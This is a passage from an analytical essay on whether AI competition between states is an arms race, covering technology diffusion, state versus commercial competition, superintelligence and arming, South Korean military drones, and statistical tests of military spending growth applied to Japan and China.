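Ding also compared countries' innovation and diffusion using the Global Innovation Index, in which a United Nations agency ranks countries on dozens of indicators. He counted some indicators, such as the quality of a country's top three universities, as measures of innovation and others, such as links between universities and businesses, as measures of diffusion. In the 2020 index, China's average rank was 13.8 for innovation and 47.2 for diffusion, while the United States averaged 11.9 and 26.9. Both countries ranked lower on diffusion, so some of the drop may come from the choice of indicators, but China's drop was more than twice as large.

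Model counts can mislead in the same way. Chinese laboratories released more than 100 large language models in the first half of 2023, in what became known as the "Hundred Model War". Leiphone, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that year that many companies did not really use large models, because the models performed poorly on specialised industrial tasks and cost too much to adapt.

Critics accept much of Ding's history but doubt that it helps with forecasting. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a set of reviews of Ding's book with his reply, Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight unless we can tell in advance which technologies are general-purpose. Ding answers that patents can give researchers an early indication, if they check how many different fields use a technology's vocabulary. The objection is much weaker for AI, because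 people already use it for so many things. Drezner's other objection is harder to answer. General-purpose technologies can take decades to raise productivity, so the countries that adopt AI fastest in 2026 may not be visibly stronger for a long time.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, in the same set of reviews, think Ding identifies good institutions by noticing which countries succeeded. They also ask what happens to a country that spreads a technology widely but depends on foreigners for the platforms and parts. The historian Victor Seow asks who decides what counts as successful uptake, a question that applies directly to the choice between counting people and counting firms. Ding maintains that the United States is well placed to win the contest to spread AI, while Bego expects China and smaller countries to be better placed in adoption than at the frontier. Microsoft's ranking seems to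 support Bego, but it counts chatbot users, and Ding's argument depends on engineers and on businesses that can absorb new tools, which the ranking doesn't measure.

Ding limits his argument to economic growth, which underpins national power in the long run. He told the senators that measures of innovation might rightly come first for prestige, control over supply chains and military power. He added that armed forces also have a diffusion problem, because a military can be the first to field an advanced system without getting every branch and unit to use it.

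### Separating firms' profits from states' advantage

The figures so far are for countries, but companies carry out most of the activity they measure. The leading AI firms are American and Chinese, and they compete for customers in a market with few sellers. The Bennett School essay warns against treating this competition between companies as competition between the two countries. If OpenAI takes a customer from Google, the United States neither gains nor loses, and the same is often true when a French firm switches from an American model to a Chinese one.

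To separate commercial competition from competition between states, an analyst can ask whether a firm would have made a particular investment anyway. A company that builds a data centre because customers are waiting for it is pursuing profit, even if its chief executive talks about beating China. If a government pays the company to build at home, the payment is state policy. The analyst then needs to know why the government paid, since states fund technology to cure diseases, create jobs or win elections as well as to compete with other states.

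| State act | Competitive if it is meant to | Probably not competitive if it is meant to |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | Build a domestic industry that can match or beat a rival's | Help hospitals or small firms to use AI, whoever supplies it |
| Export controls | Slow another state's progress | Keep dangerous products from criminals |
| Sovereign AI programmes (efforts to secure AI that foreigners can't cut off) | Win foreign markets or gain leverage over other states | Keep public services running if a foreign supplier withdraws |
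| Public purchasing | Give domestic AI firms their first large customer | Get the best service for the price |

Many policies belong in both columns. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the government took 25 per cent of the proceeds, so a control meant to hold back a rival also became a source of revenue (Babic and Wong 2026). Sovereign AI is even harder to classify. Vietnam has built its programme around a national champion, FPT, and research on local language models, but it encourages talent, data and computing to cross its borders. India has invested in public digital systems and sells them to other countries. India's programme looks more like competition than Vietnam's, which looks more like insurance.

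A Cambridge University report quoted in the Bennett School essay found that British innovation policy funded computing and research without connecting them to institutional commitments to adopt the results. A large subsidy of that kind would show that Britain was competing in research but would provide very little evidence about adoption.

American AI firms have also moved closer to the state. In *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?* (2022), Diehl and Lambach described American government ambitions and private innovation as fairly separate, citing Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project. By 2026 Bego was describing the rise of "patriotic tech", with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet all seeking defence contracts. Presenting their work as a national cause helps firms get contracts and political support, so an analyst should count a defence contract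 as a state act but disregard the firm's patriotic claims.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE shows how a state can compete hard in AI without competing mainly over weapons. Microsoft estimates that the share of the country's working-age population using AI rose from 59.4 per cent earlier in 2025 to 64.0 per cent at the end of the year and 70.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Income explains part of the high rate, but the United States is also rich and had less than half the UAE's rate.

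Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the lead of the UAE and other top countries to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government adoption. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* reports that the UAE has run an AI summer camp for seven years, among other training schemes. It credits early training with making people familiar enough with AI to take up chatbots quickly when they appeared. About 67 per cent of people in the UAE trust AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States, but this does not prove that trust caused adoption, since people may also come to trust tools they already use.

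These are state acts meant to improve a country's position, so they count as technological competition at the adoption stage. A country can do well at this stage without leading in research or deployment. Microsoft's researchers concluded that good infrastructure and coordinated policy can produce rapid adoption even in places with no frontier models or data centres. The UAE also leads in the share of people who use AI rather than the number. It has about 11 million inhabitants, so even 70 per cent of its working-age population is only a few million users, compared with the 515 million that Digital Watch reports for China in early 2025.

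The UAE also has armed forces and an arms industry, and examining its military purchases separately might lead to a different label for them. Summer camps and government chatbots would not be evidence for that label. Ranking "first in the world for AI" is not a sign of arming, because almost nothing the ranking measures has to do with arming.

### A "geopolitical innovation race"

Some researchers think competition over AI needs a new name. For a 2025 article, *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, Stefka Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. They examined what each government thought it could win or lose, who was supposed to do the work, what the motives were, and what it took AI to be. In an arms race, one would expect governments to treat every gain as a rival's loss, act as single units, care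 mainly about security and regard AI as a weapon.

The papers did not fit that picture well. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter report in their German summary of the findings, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), that governments wavered between treating AI as a contest with one winner and treating it as something that could benefit everyone. China, the United States and the EU all described networks of firms, ministries and universities, but China's was led by the state, while the United States stressed free markets and the EU stressed regulation. Governments cared about economic growth and status as well as security. Some papers mentioned weapons, such as "killer bees" in one Chinese document, but they more often presented AI as a key technology for the economy and society.

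The researchers therefore propose the term *geopolitical innovation race*, meaning competition for technological supremacy alongside cooperation among firms, states and research institutions. They found the ordinary economic term "innovation race" too narrow because it leaves out rivalry between states.

The study is good evidence of how governments described AI, which helps identify their motives, but weaker evidence of what they did. A public strategy paper is likely to mention growth and cooperation, and a government would probably put its weapons plans elsewhere. Most of the papers cited in the summary date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT. Schmid and colleagues note that the American state and industry have drawn closer since 2025. Their term is a reasonable description of technological competition between rivals, but there could also be an arms race in particular weapons at the same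 time.

### Whether frontier research is itself a form of arming

The possibility of *superintelligence*, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, seriously challenges the distinction between technological competition and arming. If the first state to have such a system could defeat any other, the research that produced it would matter more than any number of tanks, and it would seem odd to classify that research as ordinary technological competition.

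*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what would have to be true for states to race to superintelligence for military dominance. Superintelligence would need to bring a very rapid leap in military capability, because gradual progress would let other states keep up or step in to stop it. It would also need to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a state that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would not be defenceless. Finally, governments would have to know all this and put their own survival first.

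Under those assumptions, the research would affect a rival much as a weapons programme would. The rival would have to match it, sabotage it or attack the data centres and chip factories behind it before the system was ready. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman see "significant analogies" with arms races. They take the assumptions from people who want the United States to race, without arguing that they are correct, and reply that the same assumptions make racing reckless because it could cause a war, a loss of control over the system, or an extreme concentration of power at home. They conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint to racing and would race only if they expected others to.

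They do not extend the argument to every kind of advanced AI. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match people across most mental tasks, they think, like Ding, that a state might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy rather than by developing it first. The case for treating research as arming therefore depends on a sudden leap, and it weakens if the benefits arrive gradually.

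In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the mere possibility that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest might set off an intense security dilemma and an arms race. They describe three dangers: a rival could win, the race could cause a war, and people could lose control of AI altogether. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. But governments can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, so two sides could each believe they were ahead.

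Rendall and colleagues also report doubts. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think rivals would soon erase any advantage through spying. Rendall and colleagues answer that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. This is a sound point about the danger of war, but it doesn't make AI research a form of arming, since Britain and Russia could also alarm each other by building railways.

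Lewis takes the opposite view, arguing that AI is software rather than a weapon and that turning it into something deadly is difficult. He objects that people leap from better software to greater power without considering the many steps in between. Diehl and Lambach agree that AI is at most a component of weapons, and quote the philosopher Peter Asaro's suggestion that "math race" would be a more accurate term. This argument is persuasive for the AI that most firms sell and most people use, but much less so for superintelligence, because a system that could plan and carry out those steps by itself would remove the obstacle Lewis relies on. Diehl and Lambach concede that such a system could start a global arms race, though in 2022 they described it as a distant prospect, if it was possible at all. By October 2026, however, Rendall and colleagues were writing that many people expected AGI within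 a decade and that a few thought it had already arrived.

The history of nuclear physics suggests that whether research counts as arming depends more on who sponsors it and why than on its subject. Chemists in Berlin were doing research when they split the uranium atom in 1938, though physicists soon saw that it might lead to a bomb. By 1943 scientists at Los Alamos were studying much the same physics, but they were plainly arming, because a government directed and paid for their work and intended to use the result as a weapon.

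By that standard, a firm that trains a more capable model to sell to customers is engaged in technological competition, even if the model might one day have enormous military value. The research becomes arming when a state directs or pays for it to gain a military advantage. Secrecy, military control of the results and plans to use them against a rival would be evidence of this. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but that seems optimistic, since a firm could pursue superintelligence by improving the same models it sells to banks and schools. The analyst may have to classify part of a company's work as commercial and part as military.

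In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Such a programme would count as arming from the day it began if it had a military purpose, even if it never produced a superintelligence. It would become part of an arms race if a rival responded with its own programme and both sides kept accelerating.

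## Recognising military modernisation that uses automation or autonomy

A government that builds a superintelligence to defeat its rivals is arming, but most military AI is far more ordinary. Armed forces buy software to schedule repairs, cameras to monitor fences and drones to scout nearby terrain. Some of these purchases are moves in an arms race, while others would have happened even without rivals. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know why armed forces modernise when they aren't in an arms race.

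### Why armed forces modernise without a race

Buzan described three explanations of the arms dynamic. The best known is *action and reaction*, in which states arm because their rivals do. The other two don't require a rival. *Domestic structure* covers pressure inside a state from arms firms that want orders, officers who want better equipment, and politicians who want factories in their constituencies. The *technological imperative* is pressure from the general advance of civilian and military technology. An army may have to replace its radios because nobody makes the parts any more, and the new radios will do more than the old ones even if the army didn't ask for the extra features.

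The simplest reason to buy weapons is to replace worn-out equipment. Felix Heiduk, writing for East Asia Forum in 2018, cited estimates that up to a third of the Indonesian navy's ships were not seaworthy. The Philippines had recently bought a dozen South Korean fighter jets, but its last working fighter had retired in 2005. Replacement can also come in bursts. In *Fueled by Wealth, Funneled by Politics*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Tan (2015) counted 22 major Malaysian arms orders in 2000–2005, ten in the next five years and six in the five after that. Most of the 22 were purchases Malaysia had put off during the 1997 Asian financial crisis. An analyst who looked only at those early years could have mistaken the delayed purchases for a rapid build-up.

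New equipment also tends to cost more than the equipment it replaces. In the 1980s Norman Augustine, an American aerospace executive, projected this trend and concluded that by 2054 the entire US defence budget would buy one aircraft. If a new fighter costs twice as much as the old one, an air force that replaces its fleet one for one will double its spending on fighters without adding any aircraft. Small drones can have the opposite effect, since an army can buy thousands of them without a noticeable rise in its budget. Analysts should therefore count equipment as well as spending.

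A shortage of recruits pushes armed forces towards machines. Tan found that Singapore, which has a small population, chooses weapons that deliver more firepower with fewer people. Changes in doctrine, the official ideas about how to fight, have a similar effect. Indonesia and Malaysia spent decades fighting insurgents and then turned to defending their borders and seas, which requires ships, jets and radar. Analysts should check whether the equipment fits the declared mission. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, several governments cited disaster relief as a reason to build up amphibious forces, but Koh found that the equipment exceeded what relief work needed.

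Prestige can matter as much as need. Najib Razak, then Malaysia's defence minister, justified buying Russian MiG-29 fighters by saying that Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand had American F-16s and Malaysia had nothing comparable. Tan also cites the scholar Bilveer Singh, who observed that arms purchases in the region often reflected a service chief's wish to be remembered for introducing a sophisticated weapon.

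Arms sellers also push countries to buy. Bitzinger's *A new arms race?* (2009) described a buyer's market in which arms firms could no longer survive on domestic orders. BAE Systems did only 22 per cent of its business in the United Kingdom in 2007, and France's Dassault exported 70 per cent of its output. Asian and Pacific countries imported nearly $67 billion worth of arms between 2000 and 2007, often with technology or factory work included as an incentive. Bitzinger thought such offers could shape purchases as much as threats did. The offers probably explain which weapons a country chose better than why it wanted any, since the same firms were also trying to sell to governments that bought very little.

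Obsolescence and rising costs fit the technological imperative, while prestige, industry and a lack of recruits fit domestic structure. A change in doctrine can fit either explanation or be a reaction to another army. An army may rewrite its manuals because drones have become cheap, because a new general wants to make a mark, or because a neighbouring army has rewritten its own.

### What to look for in an AI programme

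One useful sign is whether a system supports the force or attacks the enemy. *South Korea Exploring Using Hyundai Robots as Army Numbers Fall* (Shin, 2026) reports that the South Korean defence ministry is considering Hyundai robots for surveillance, reconnaissance and logistics. The candidates include a four-legged robot and an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that reduces strain on a soldier's shoulders. Machines like these are weak evidence of an arms race. Reconnaissance is harder to classify, because the same image can be used to warn a patrol or to aim artillery. The analyst should find out who receives the image and whether they can fire on what it shows.

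How far a programme has progressed also matters. A prototype shown at an arms fair may never enter service. Fielded equipment leaves more evidence, such as deliveries to named units, training courses, spare parts and repair crews. Prototypes are still worth recording, because a rival may react to one long before it works.

The third sign is whether the machine takes over an existing job, as when a camera replaces a sentry, or makes a new kind of operation possible. A drone that can hit targets 500 kilometres away does the latter if the army previously had nothing with that range. Bernard Loo, in RSIS's *Arms Races in Asia?* (2010), suggests looking at what a state buys alongside its new weapons. Southeast Asian air forces acquired supersonic fighters in the 1980s, raising fears of an arms race, but did not buy the refuelling aircraft that would have let those fighters operate far from home.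 Loo thought they were more likely replacing obsolete aircraft or showing off. For long-range drones, the equivalent purchases would be satellite links, launchers and the means of finding distant targets.

A weapon's degree of autonomy is only limited evidence of an arms race. A state in an arms race may want drones that choose their own course of action because they react faster than an enemy's operators can, but an army short of operators may want the same drones so that one person can run several.

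An arms race would produce fielded weapons that give a force new abilities, but a state catching up after years of neglect will produce them too. These signs help an analyst decide which programmes are worth testing for abnormal growth and for reaction to a rival.

### Why budgets for AI and autonomy are hard to compare

Two states' spending on military AI is hard to compare because budget labels cover different things. A line for "unmanned systems" includes remotely piloted drones, while a line for "AI" may include a chatbot that answers questions about pay. Autonomy often has no line of its own, because the price of a missile includes the software that lets it choose its route. Two ministries may also record the same language model differently, one as a weapons project and the other as office computing. Research spending comes years before purchasing, so a state that is testing prototypes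 can't be compared directly with one that is buying in bulk.

Some arms spending does not appear in the defence budget. Najib, who later served as Malaysia's prime minister and finance minister at the same time, could pay for arms from unconventional sources such as Islamic finance. Bitzinger noted that figures for Indonesia in the 2000s left out weapons bought with export credits.

Small sums can also pay for large changes. South Korea wants every member of its armed forces to learn to fly a drone. In *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장* ("Conscript pool from 330,000 to 120,000: a battlefield changed by drones, robots and AI"), the reporter Song (송, 2026) puts the programme's 2026 budget at 33 billion won, or about $24 million. That is roughly 0.05 per cent of the country's defence budget and would hardly show in a comparison of spending, yet the plan is to supply 11,265 commercial drones for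 training.

Counts of systems in service, people trained and tasks handed over to machines are safer evidence of modernisation than spending figures. If only spending figures are available, the best comparison is between a state's own figures in different years, provided the budget label has kept the same meaning.

### The debate over Southeast Asia

Scholars have been arguing about modernisation and arms races in Southeast Asia since the 1990s, long before AI was involved. In *Military Modernization in the Asia-Pacific*, Bitzinger argued that many of the region's armed forces had gone beyond "mere modernization", by which he meant replacing old fighters with better ones or buying new tanks and artillery. They were acquiring abilities they had never had. Singapore had bought six second-hand submarines from Sweden, Malaysia was buying two French-Spanish ones, and Indonesia planned to order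 six from Russia. Malaysia and Singapore were also acquiring tanker aircraft, which Loo had found missing in the 1980s.

Yet in a later article on Southeast Asia, Bitzinger concluded that the purchases did not fit the theory of arms races, and he called them "arms competition" instead. The countries were not open adversaries, did not respond to each other's orders one by one and were not trying to dominate each other. Most of them bought in small numbers. He warned that the new weapons could still contribute to a security dilemma.

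Tan, then a lieutenant colonel in Singapore's air force, examined the motives more closely in a thesis comparing Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. Together, these countries accounted for more than 60 per cent of Southeast Asian military spending from 2003. They are neighbours with a history of tension, so an arms race within the region might well have appeared among them. Tan weighed four possible drivers: available money, domestic politics, external threats and the professional need to modernise.

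Money and politics appeared to be the strongest influences on military spending in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. Malaysia's military spending rose and fell with its economy until about 2012, then stagnated while the economy kept growing. Defence's share of the Malaysian government's budget fell from about 13 per cent in 2003–2005 to 7 per cent by 2013. Singapore's military spending fell from 5.4 per cent of national income in 1998 to 3.3 per cent in 2014, even though its leaders had political backing to spend up to 6 per cent. Indonesia spent less than 1 per cent of national income throughout the period after the financial crisis.

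Threats mattered in only a few cases. Indonesia strengthened its navy partly because China's claims in the South China Sea overlapped with waters near Indonesia's Natuna Islands. Malaysia announced that it would buy a powerful radar after an armed incursion from the Sulu region of the Philippines in 2013. Modernisation was a moderate driver overall and a strong one only in Singapore, which was the first in the region to acquire several kinds of equipment, including airborne early-warning aircraft. Tan judged the overall pattern to be "maintenance" of the military status quo, with occasional moves towards arms competition for prestige.

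The evidence is good enough to rule out an arms race among the three, but Tan goes too far in arguing that one was impossible because their military modernisation had domestic causes. Economic growth explains how a government could afford submarines, but not why it wanted them. Tan also counts prestige as a domestic motive, although Najib justified the MiG-29 by listing the neighbours' aircraft. A purchase made to keep up with the neighbours is a reaction to them, even if nobody expects a war.

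Bitzinger and Tan disagree largely because Bitzinger looked mainly at what the new weapons could do, while Tan looked at why governments had bought them. Both accounts can be largely right, because a state can have reasons unrelated to its neighbours for acquiring an ability that alarms them. Heiduk judged that the region was below the threshold of an arms race but was doing more than maintaining the status quo. That seems the best summary, partly because it covers Vietnam, which bought its submarines with China in mind and whose arms imports had grown by almost 700 per cent in a decade. Tan did not study Vietnam, and accepted that the findings for three countries could not simply be extended to the rest.

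### South Korea: fewer soldiers and more drones

In South Korea, military AI has arrived during a severe shortage of soldiers. The country has the world's lowest birth rate, and all able-bodied men must serve. According to defence ministry figures that Song reports, the number of available 20-year-old men fell from 332,000 in 2019 to 257,000 in 2022. The ministry expects 228,000 in 2035 and 120,000 in 2043. The 2043 figure should be more reliable than most long-range forecasts because the men who will turn 20 that year were born in 2023.

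The shortage has already shrunk the armed forces by 20 per cent in six years, to 450,000 troops, according to Reuters' *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years* (2025). The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026) reports that the number of conscripts could fall from 220,000 in 2025 to about 160,000 in the coming years.

Some of the proposed remedies for the troop shortage have little to do with machines. *Should women serve?* (Park, 2026) reports that lawmakers returned to the question of conscripting women in October 2026. *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (Yi, 2026) describes a proposal to cut ordinary service from 18 months to ten and expand the corps of technically trained sergeants. Lawmakers would have little reason to reconsider drafting women if the shortage were only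 an excuse to buy drones.

The ministry's plans for machines are still ambitious. It wants about 30 times as many drones by 2040, though it has not published the present number or the target. In June 2026 it announced that it would produce 110,000 drones by 2029 and train 500,000 "drone warriors", according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to train 500,000 'drone warriors' to counter North Korea* (2026). Bahk (2026), in *Korea launches joint drone headquarters*, explains that the ministry means to train all its service members, rather than 500,000 specialists.

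The programmes look quite different from one another once they are sorted by the three signs:

| Programme | Support or weapon | Stage in late 2026 | Existing or new role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surveillance on the front line | Support | Under review; the aim is to cut guards from about 22,000 to 6,000 by about 2040 | Replaces sentries |
| Hyundai robots | Support | Partnership under discussion | Takes over scouting and carrying |
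| Cheap reconnaissance and attack drones | Both | Entering service from 2028, with more than 20,000 by 2030 | Adds to patrols and artillery |
| K-LUCAS long-range attack drone | Weapon | Due before 2030 | Adds a way to hit air defences and distant targets |
| AI drone swarms | Mainly weapons | In development | New |

A lack of recruits explains the first two rows well, because the machines would do jobs that soldiers do now. It explains the attack drones less well. In a later article, *드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다* ("If drones increase 30-fold, will troop numbers fall?"), Song points out that drones do not reduce staff in proportion to their numbers. The American MQ-9 Reaper flies without anyone on board, but it needs a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground, maintenance crews and a satellite link. An army that only wanted to manage with fewer people would probably automate its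 fences and warehouses first.

North Korea has up to 1.3 million troops, nearly three times as many as the South, according to the American broadcaster KION. The South Korean defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said in June that the North was improving its own unmanned systems, and his ministry presented its drone plan as a response. But the North has been a threat since 1950, so its existence can't explain why the South's plans changed so much in the 2020s. The change can be explained by three newer developments: the South has fewer young men, the North has better drones, and both Koreas have seen in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East what cheap drones can do. Lessons from those wars could lead both sides to build up at the same time, even if neither was reacting to the other.

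Other influences have little to do with the North or the birth rate. The government wants drones made entirely from South Korean components, partly because it distrusts Chinese ones, and intends to use military orders to build a domestic drone industry. It also dissolved the military's drone operations command, a change that belongs under domestic structure. It did so after the previous president, Yoon Suk-yeol, faced allegations over a drone incursion into the North. Prosecutors said the incursion was meant to justify his declaration of martial law, and in June a court sentenced him to 30 years in prison.

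The budget reflects the same mixture of motives. Nishanth P and Sankar report in *South Korea's defence budget to exceed USD50 billion for first time* that the ministry has requested 73.27 trillion won ($53.9 billion) for 2027, about 8 per cent more than in 2026. The ministry cites a changing security environment and declining personnel numbers. About a sixth of the money, 12.17 trillion won, is for taking over wartime command of South Korean forces from the United States, and that part has grown by 35 per cent. The budget also includes reconnaissance drones and missile defences against the North.

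The front-line sensors and logistics robots are best classified as modernisation, even though the front line exists because of North Korea. The attack drones may be part of a mutual build-up, but whether they belong to an arms race depends on what the North is doing and why.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

The purchases discussed so far were recognisably military. An observer may not be able to tell whether an AI purchase is military, because AI is *dual-use*, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* points out that nearly every technology is dual-use to some degree, and proposes two measures of how much trouble this causes.

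*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military activity from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions are developed the same way, whether they are deployed differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A warship's size and shape set it apart from a cargo vessel. In the 1970s, American and Soviet space rockets used much the same technology as nuclear missiles, but the space rockets stood above ground at launch centres while the missiles sat in underground silos on remote ranges.

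Military AI is hard to identify by most of these criteria. A model is a file with no distinctive shape. Military and civilian models can come from the same engineers and data centres, and new instructions may be enough to adapt a warehouse model for use in a military headquarters. Deployment is the most promising sign, since a model that an artillery brigade uses every day is clearly military, but outsiders may never learn that the brigade has it.

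*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost per unit. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but not very integrated, because it is expensive and has few uses. Vaynman and Volpe rate drones as both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. An analyst can therefore learn less from a sudden increase in drone production than from one in uranium enrichment capacity. A state has few possible reasons to treble its enrichment capacity, but one that trebles its output of small drones may be supplying farmers, film crews, its army or all of them.

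South Korea's training drones are commercial models, and the ministry wants faster access to civilian technology. A factory that expands in 2027 could be serving civilian and military buyers from the same production line. An analyst can learn more from what accompanies the drones than from the factory's expansion. Examples include warheads, radio links that resist jamming, and operators who belong to combat units.

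Neighbouring governments face the same uncertainty as the analyst and have more at stake, so even a state that is only replacing its sentries with automated systems may alarm them. Dual-use technology worsens the security dilemma in this way.

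## Testing whether military effort is growing abnormally fast

An arms race requires unusually rapid arming, so the analyst first has to decide what rate is usual. Scholars have proposed several tests. Most start with figures for national military spending, which need some preparation.

### Preparing the figures

The first step is to adjust spending for inflation. Iran's military spending rose in 2025 in its own currency, but prices rose by 42 per cent, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) recorded a real fall of 5.6 per cent. Parts of a budget need the same adjustment. Iran's allocation to the company that makes its military aircraft and drones rose by 50 per cent. If that figure is before inflation, as budget figures usually are, the real increase was about 6 per cent.

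The analyst should then find out what the total includes. SIPRI, for example, counts financial military aid as part of the donor's spending. American military spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mainly because the United States cut this aid, so the fall is poor evidence that the country was arming itself more slowly.

It is also best to take all the figures from one organisation. As Our World in Data's *Military spending* explains, SIPRI tries above all to keep each country's definition of military spending the same from year to year. Its figures suit a growth test because they are better for tracking one country over time than for comparing two countries closely. But SIPRI revises its figures, so old editions go out of date. *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2024* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) put the growth of world military spending in 2024 at 9.4 per cent, which SIPRI revised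 to 9.7 per cent a year later.

### The tests

Wallace's test compares the growth rate of each state's real military spending, smoothed so that one odd year doesn't dominate, with a normal rate of 4 to 5 per cent a year, which he took from the historical average. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he expected growth in an arms race to be above 10 per cent, and sometimes as high as 20 to 25. Growth between 5 and 10 per cent is faster than normal but too slow to count as a race.

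The political scientist Paul Diehl (not the Carlo Diehl who writes with Lambach) tests whether both states increased their military spending or personnel at a rate of 8 per cent or more a year over three years. The analyst has to decide whether growth must reach 8 per cent in every year or only on average. *A Twist of Truth* (Morrow 1989) describes Diehl's original test as one of average growth. *mmb_war*, a dataset of confrontations between rivals, uses the stricter yearly version, along with historical evidence of whom the arming was aimed at.

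The two versions of the test can easily disagree. Suppose a navy pays for a batch of frigates, and military spending grows by 20 per cent in the first year, 2 per cent in the second and 4 per cent in the third. Average growth is 8.4 per cent a year, which is enough to pass, but two of the three years fall well short. The average suits weapons that countries buy in bursts, but one year of very high growth can make up for two years of low growth, so it is safest to report both results.

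Three years is long enough to exclude most brief surges. In 2025, after their armed conflict in May, India raised its military spending by 8.9 per cent and Pakistan by 11 per cent. In 2024, India's spending had grown by 1.6 per cent and Pakistan's had fallen by 5.1 per cent.

Michael Horn's test, from the 1980s, compares each state with its own past. Both states must meet two conditions. Average growth over a recent period (Horn tried six years and twelve) must be higher than the state's long-run average, which Horn calculated from data for 1816 to 1980, and growth must be faster in the second half of the recent period than in the first. The test is good at detecting a change of pace, but it can give odd results. A state that moves from 1 per cent growth to 3 per cent may pass, while one that grows by a steady 15 per cent for twelve years fails because its growth isn't accelerating.

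Buzan's test is whether military spending is rising as a share of national income, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). A rising share means the armed forces are taking resources that could have gone elsewhere. This test filters out countries that spend more only because they have become richer. But the share also depends on the economy. Saudi Arabia's military spending rose by 12 per cent in real terms between 2016 and 2025, while its share of GDP fell from 9.2 to 6.5 per cent. In a recession, the share can rise even if military spending does not.

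Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou compare each state with its own baseline, but adjust that baseline as the rivalry changes. They divide the history of Greece and Turkey into periods of severe rivalry and calmer periods, such as 1934 to 1957, and calculate each state's average growth separately for each period. They record a mutual build-up whenever both states' growth exceeds their averages for that period. Using separate averages is sensible because spending that is normal between hostile neighbours would be strange between friendly ones. However, the threshold is low. If each state is above its own average in about half of all years, two unrelated states will both be above average in about a quarter of them. Nioutsikos and colleagues therefore treat these overlaps as periods for historians to examine for motives.

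The choice of test can change the results a great deal. Wallace, Diehl and Horn all used the same data on serious disputes between states. According to Morrow, Wallace found arms races before 28 disputes and Diehl before 12, while Horn found 15 with the six-year period and 13 with the twelve-year one. Part of the gap arose because only Wallace split disputes among several states into separate pairs. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, later used both Diehl's and Horn's measures to test whether arms races make disputes more likely to end in war, and got the same broad answer with each. Some wrong labels are tolerable in a statistical study of many disputes, but not when an analyst is studying one pair of states.

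### Why multiplying growth rates misleads

Wallace needed one number for each pair of states, so he multiplied their smoothed growth rates together. He expected the result to be high only if both states were arming quickly. The arithmetic doesn't work that way:

| State A's growth (%) | State B's growth (%) | Product | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 49 | 7 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
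| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| −10 | −10 | 100 | −10 |

When growth rates are multiplied, a very high one can make up for a very low one. In the second row, one state is arming very fast while the other is growing at less than half of Wallace's normal rate, yet the pair scores slightly higher than two states both growing at 7 per cent. The fourth row is even more one-sided, but the pair scores the same as two states both growing at 10 per cent. In the last row, both states are disarming and still get a high score, so anyone using the formula has to remove negative rates first.

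A simple fix is to use the lower of the two rates, which is high only if both are. Diehl's and Horn's tests have the same advantage because each state must pass separately.

### Japan and China since 2022

Japan launched a military build-up plan in 2022 that emphasises long-range missiles and air defence. China has increased its military spending for 31 years in a row. SIPRI's inflation-adjusted figures make it possible to test whether the two countries' military effort is growing abnormally fast. The growth rates for 2025 come from SIPRI's latest edition, those for 2024 from Liang and colleagues, and those for 2023 from the edition before that.

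| | Growth in 2023 (%) | 2024 (%) | 2025 (%) | Average per year (%) | Share of GDP, 2016 (%) | Share of GDP, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 11 | 21 | 9.7 | 13.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| China | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Over the three years, Japan's spending grew by about 47 per cent and China's by about 22 per cent.

By Wallace's rates, Japan's military effort was growing fast enough for an arms race. China's was growing faster than normal but didn't reach 10 per cent, so the pair fails the test. Multiplying their average growth rates gives 94, close to the 100 for two states each growing at 10 per cent. For 2024 alone the product is 147, about the same as for two states each growing at 12 per cent. Japan's exceptional year accounts for most of that score.

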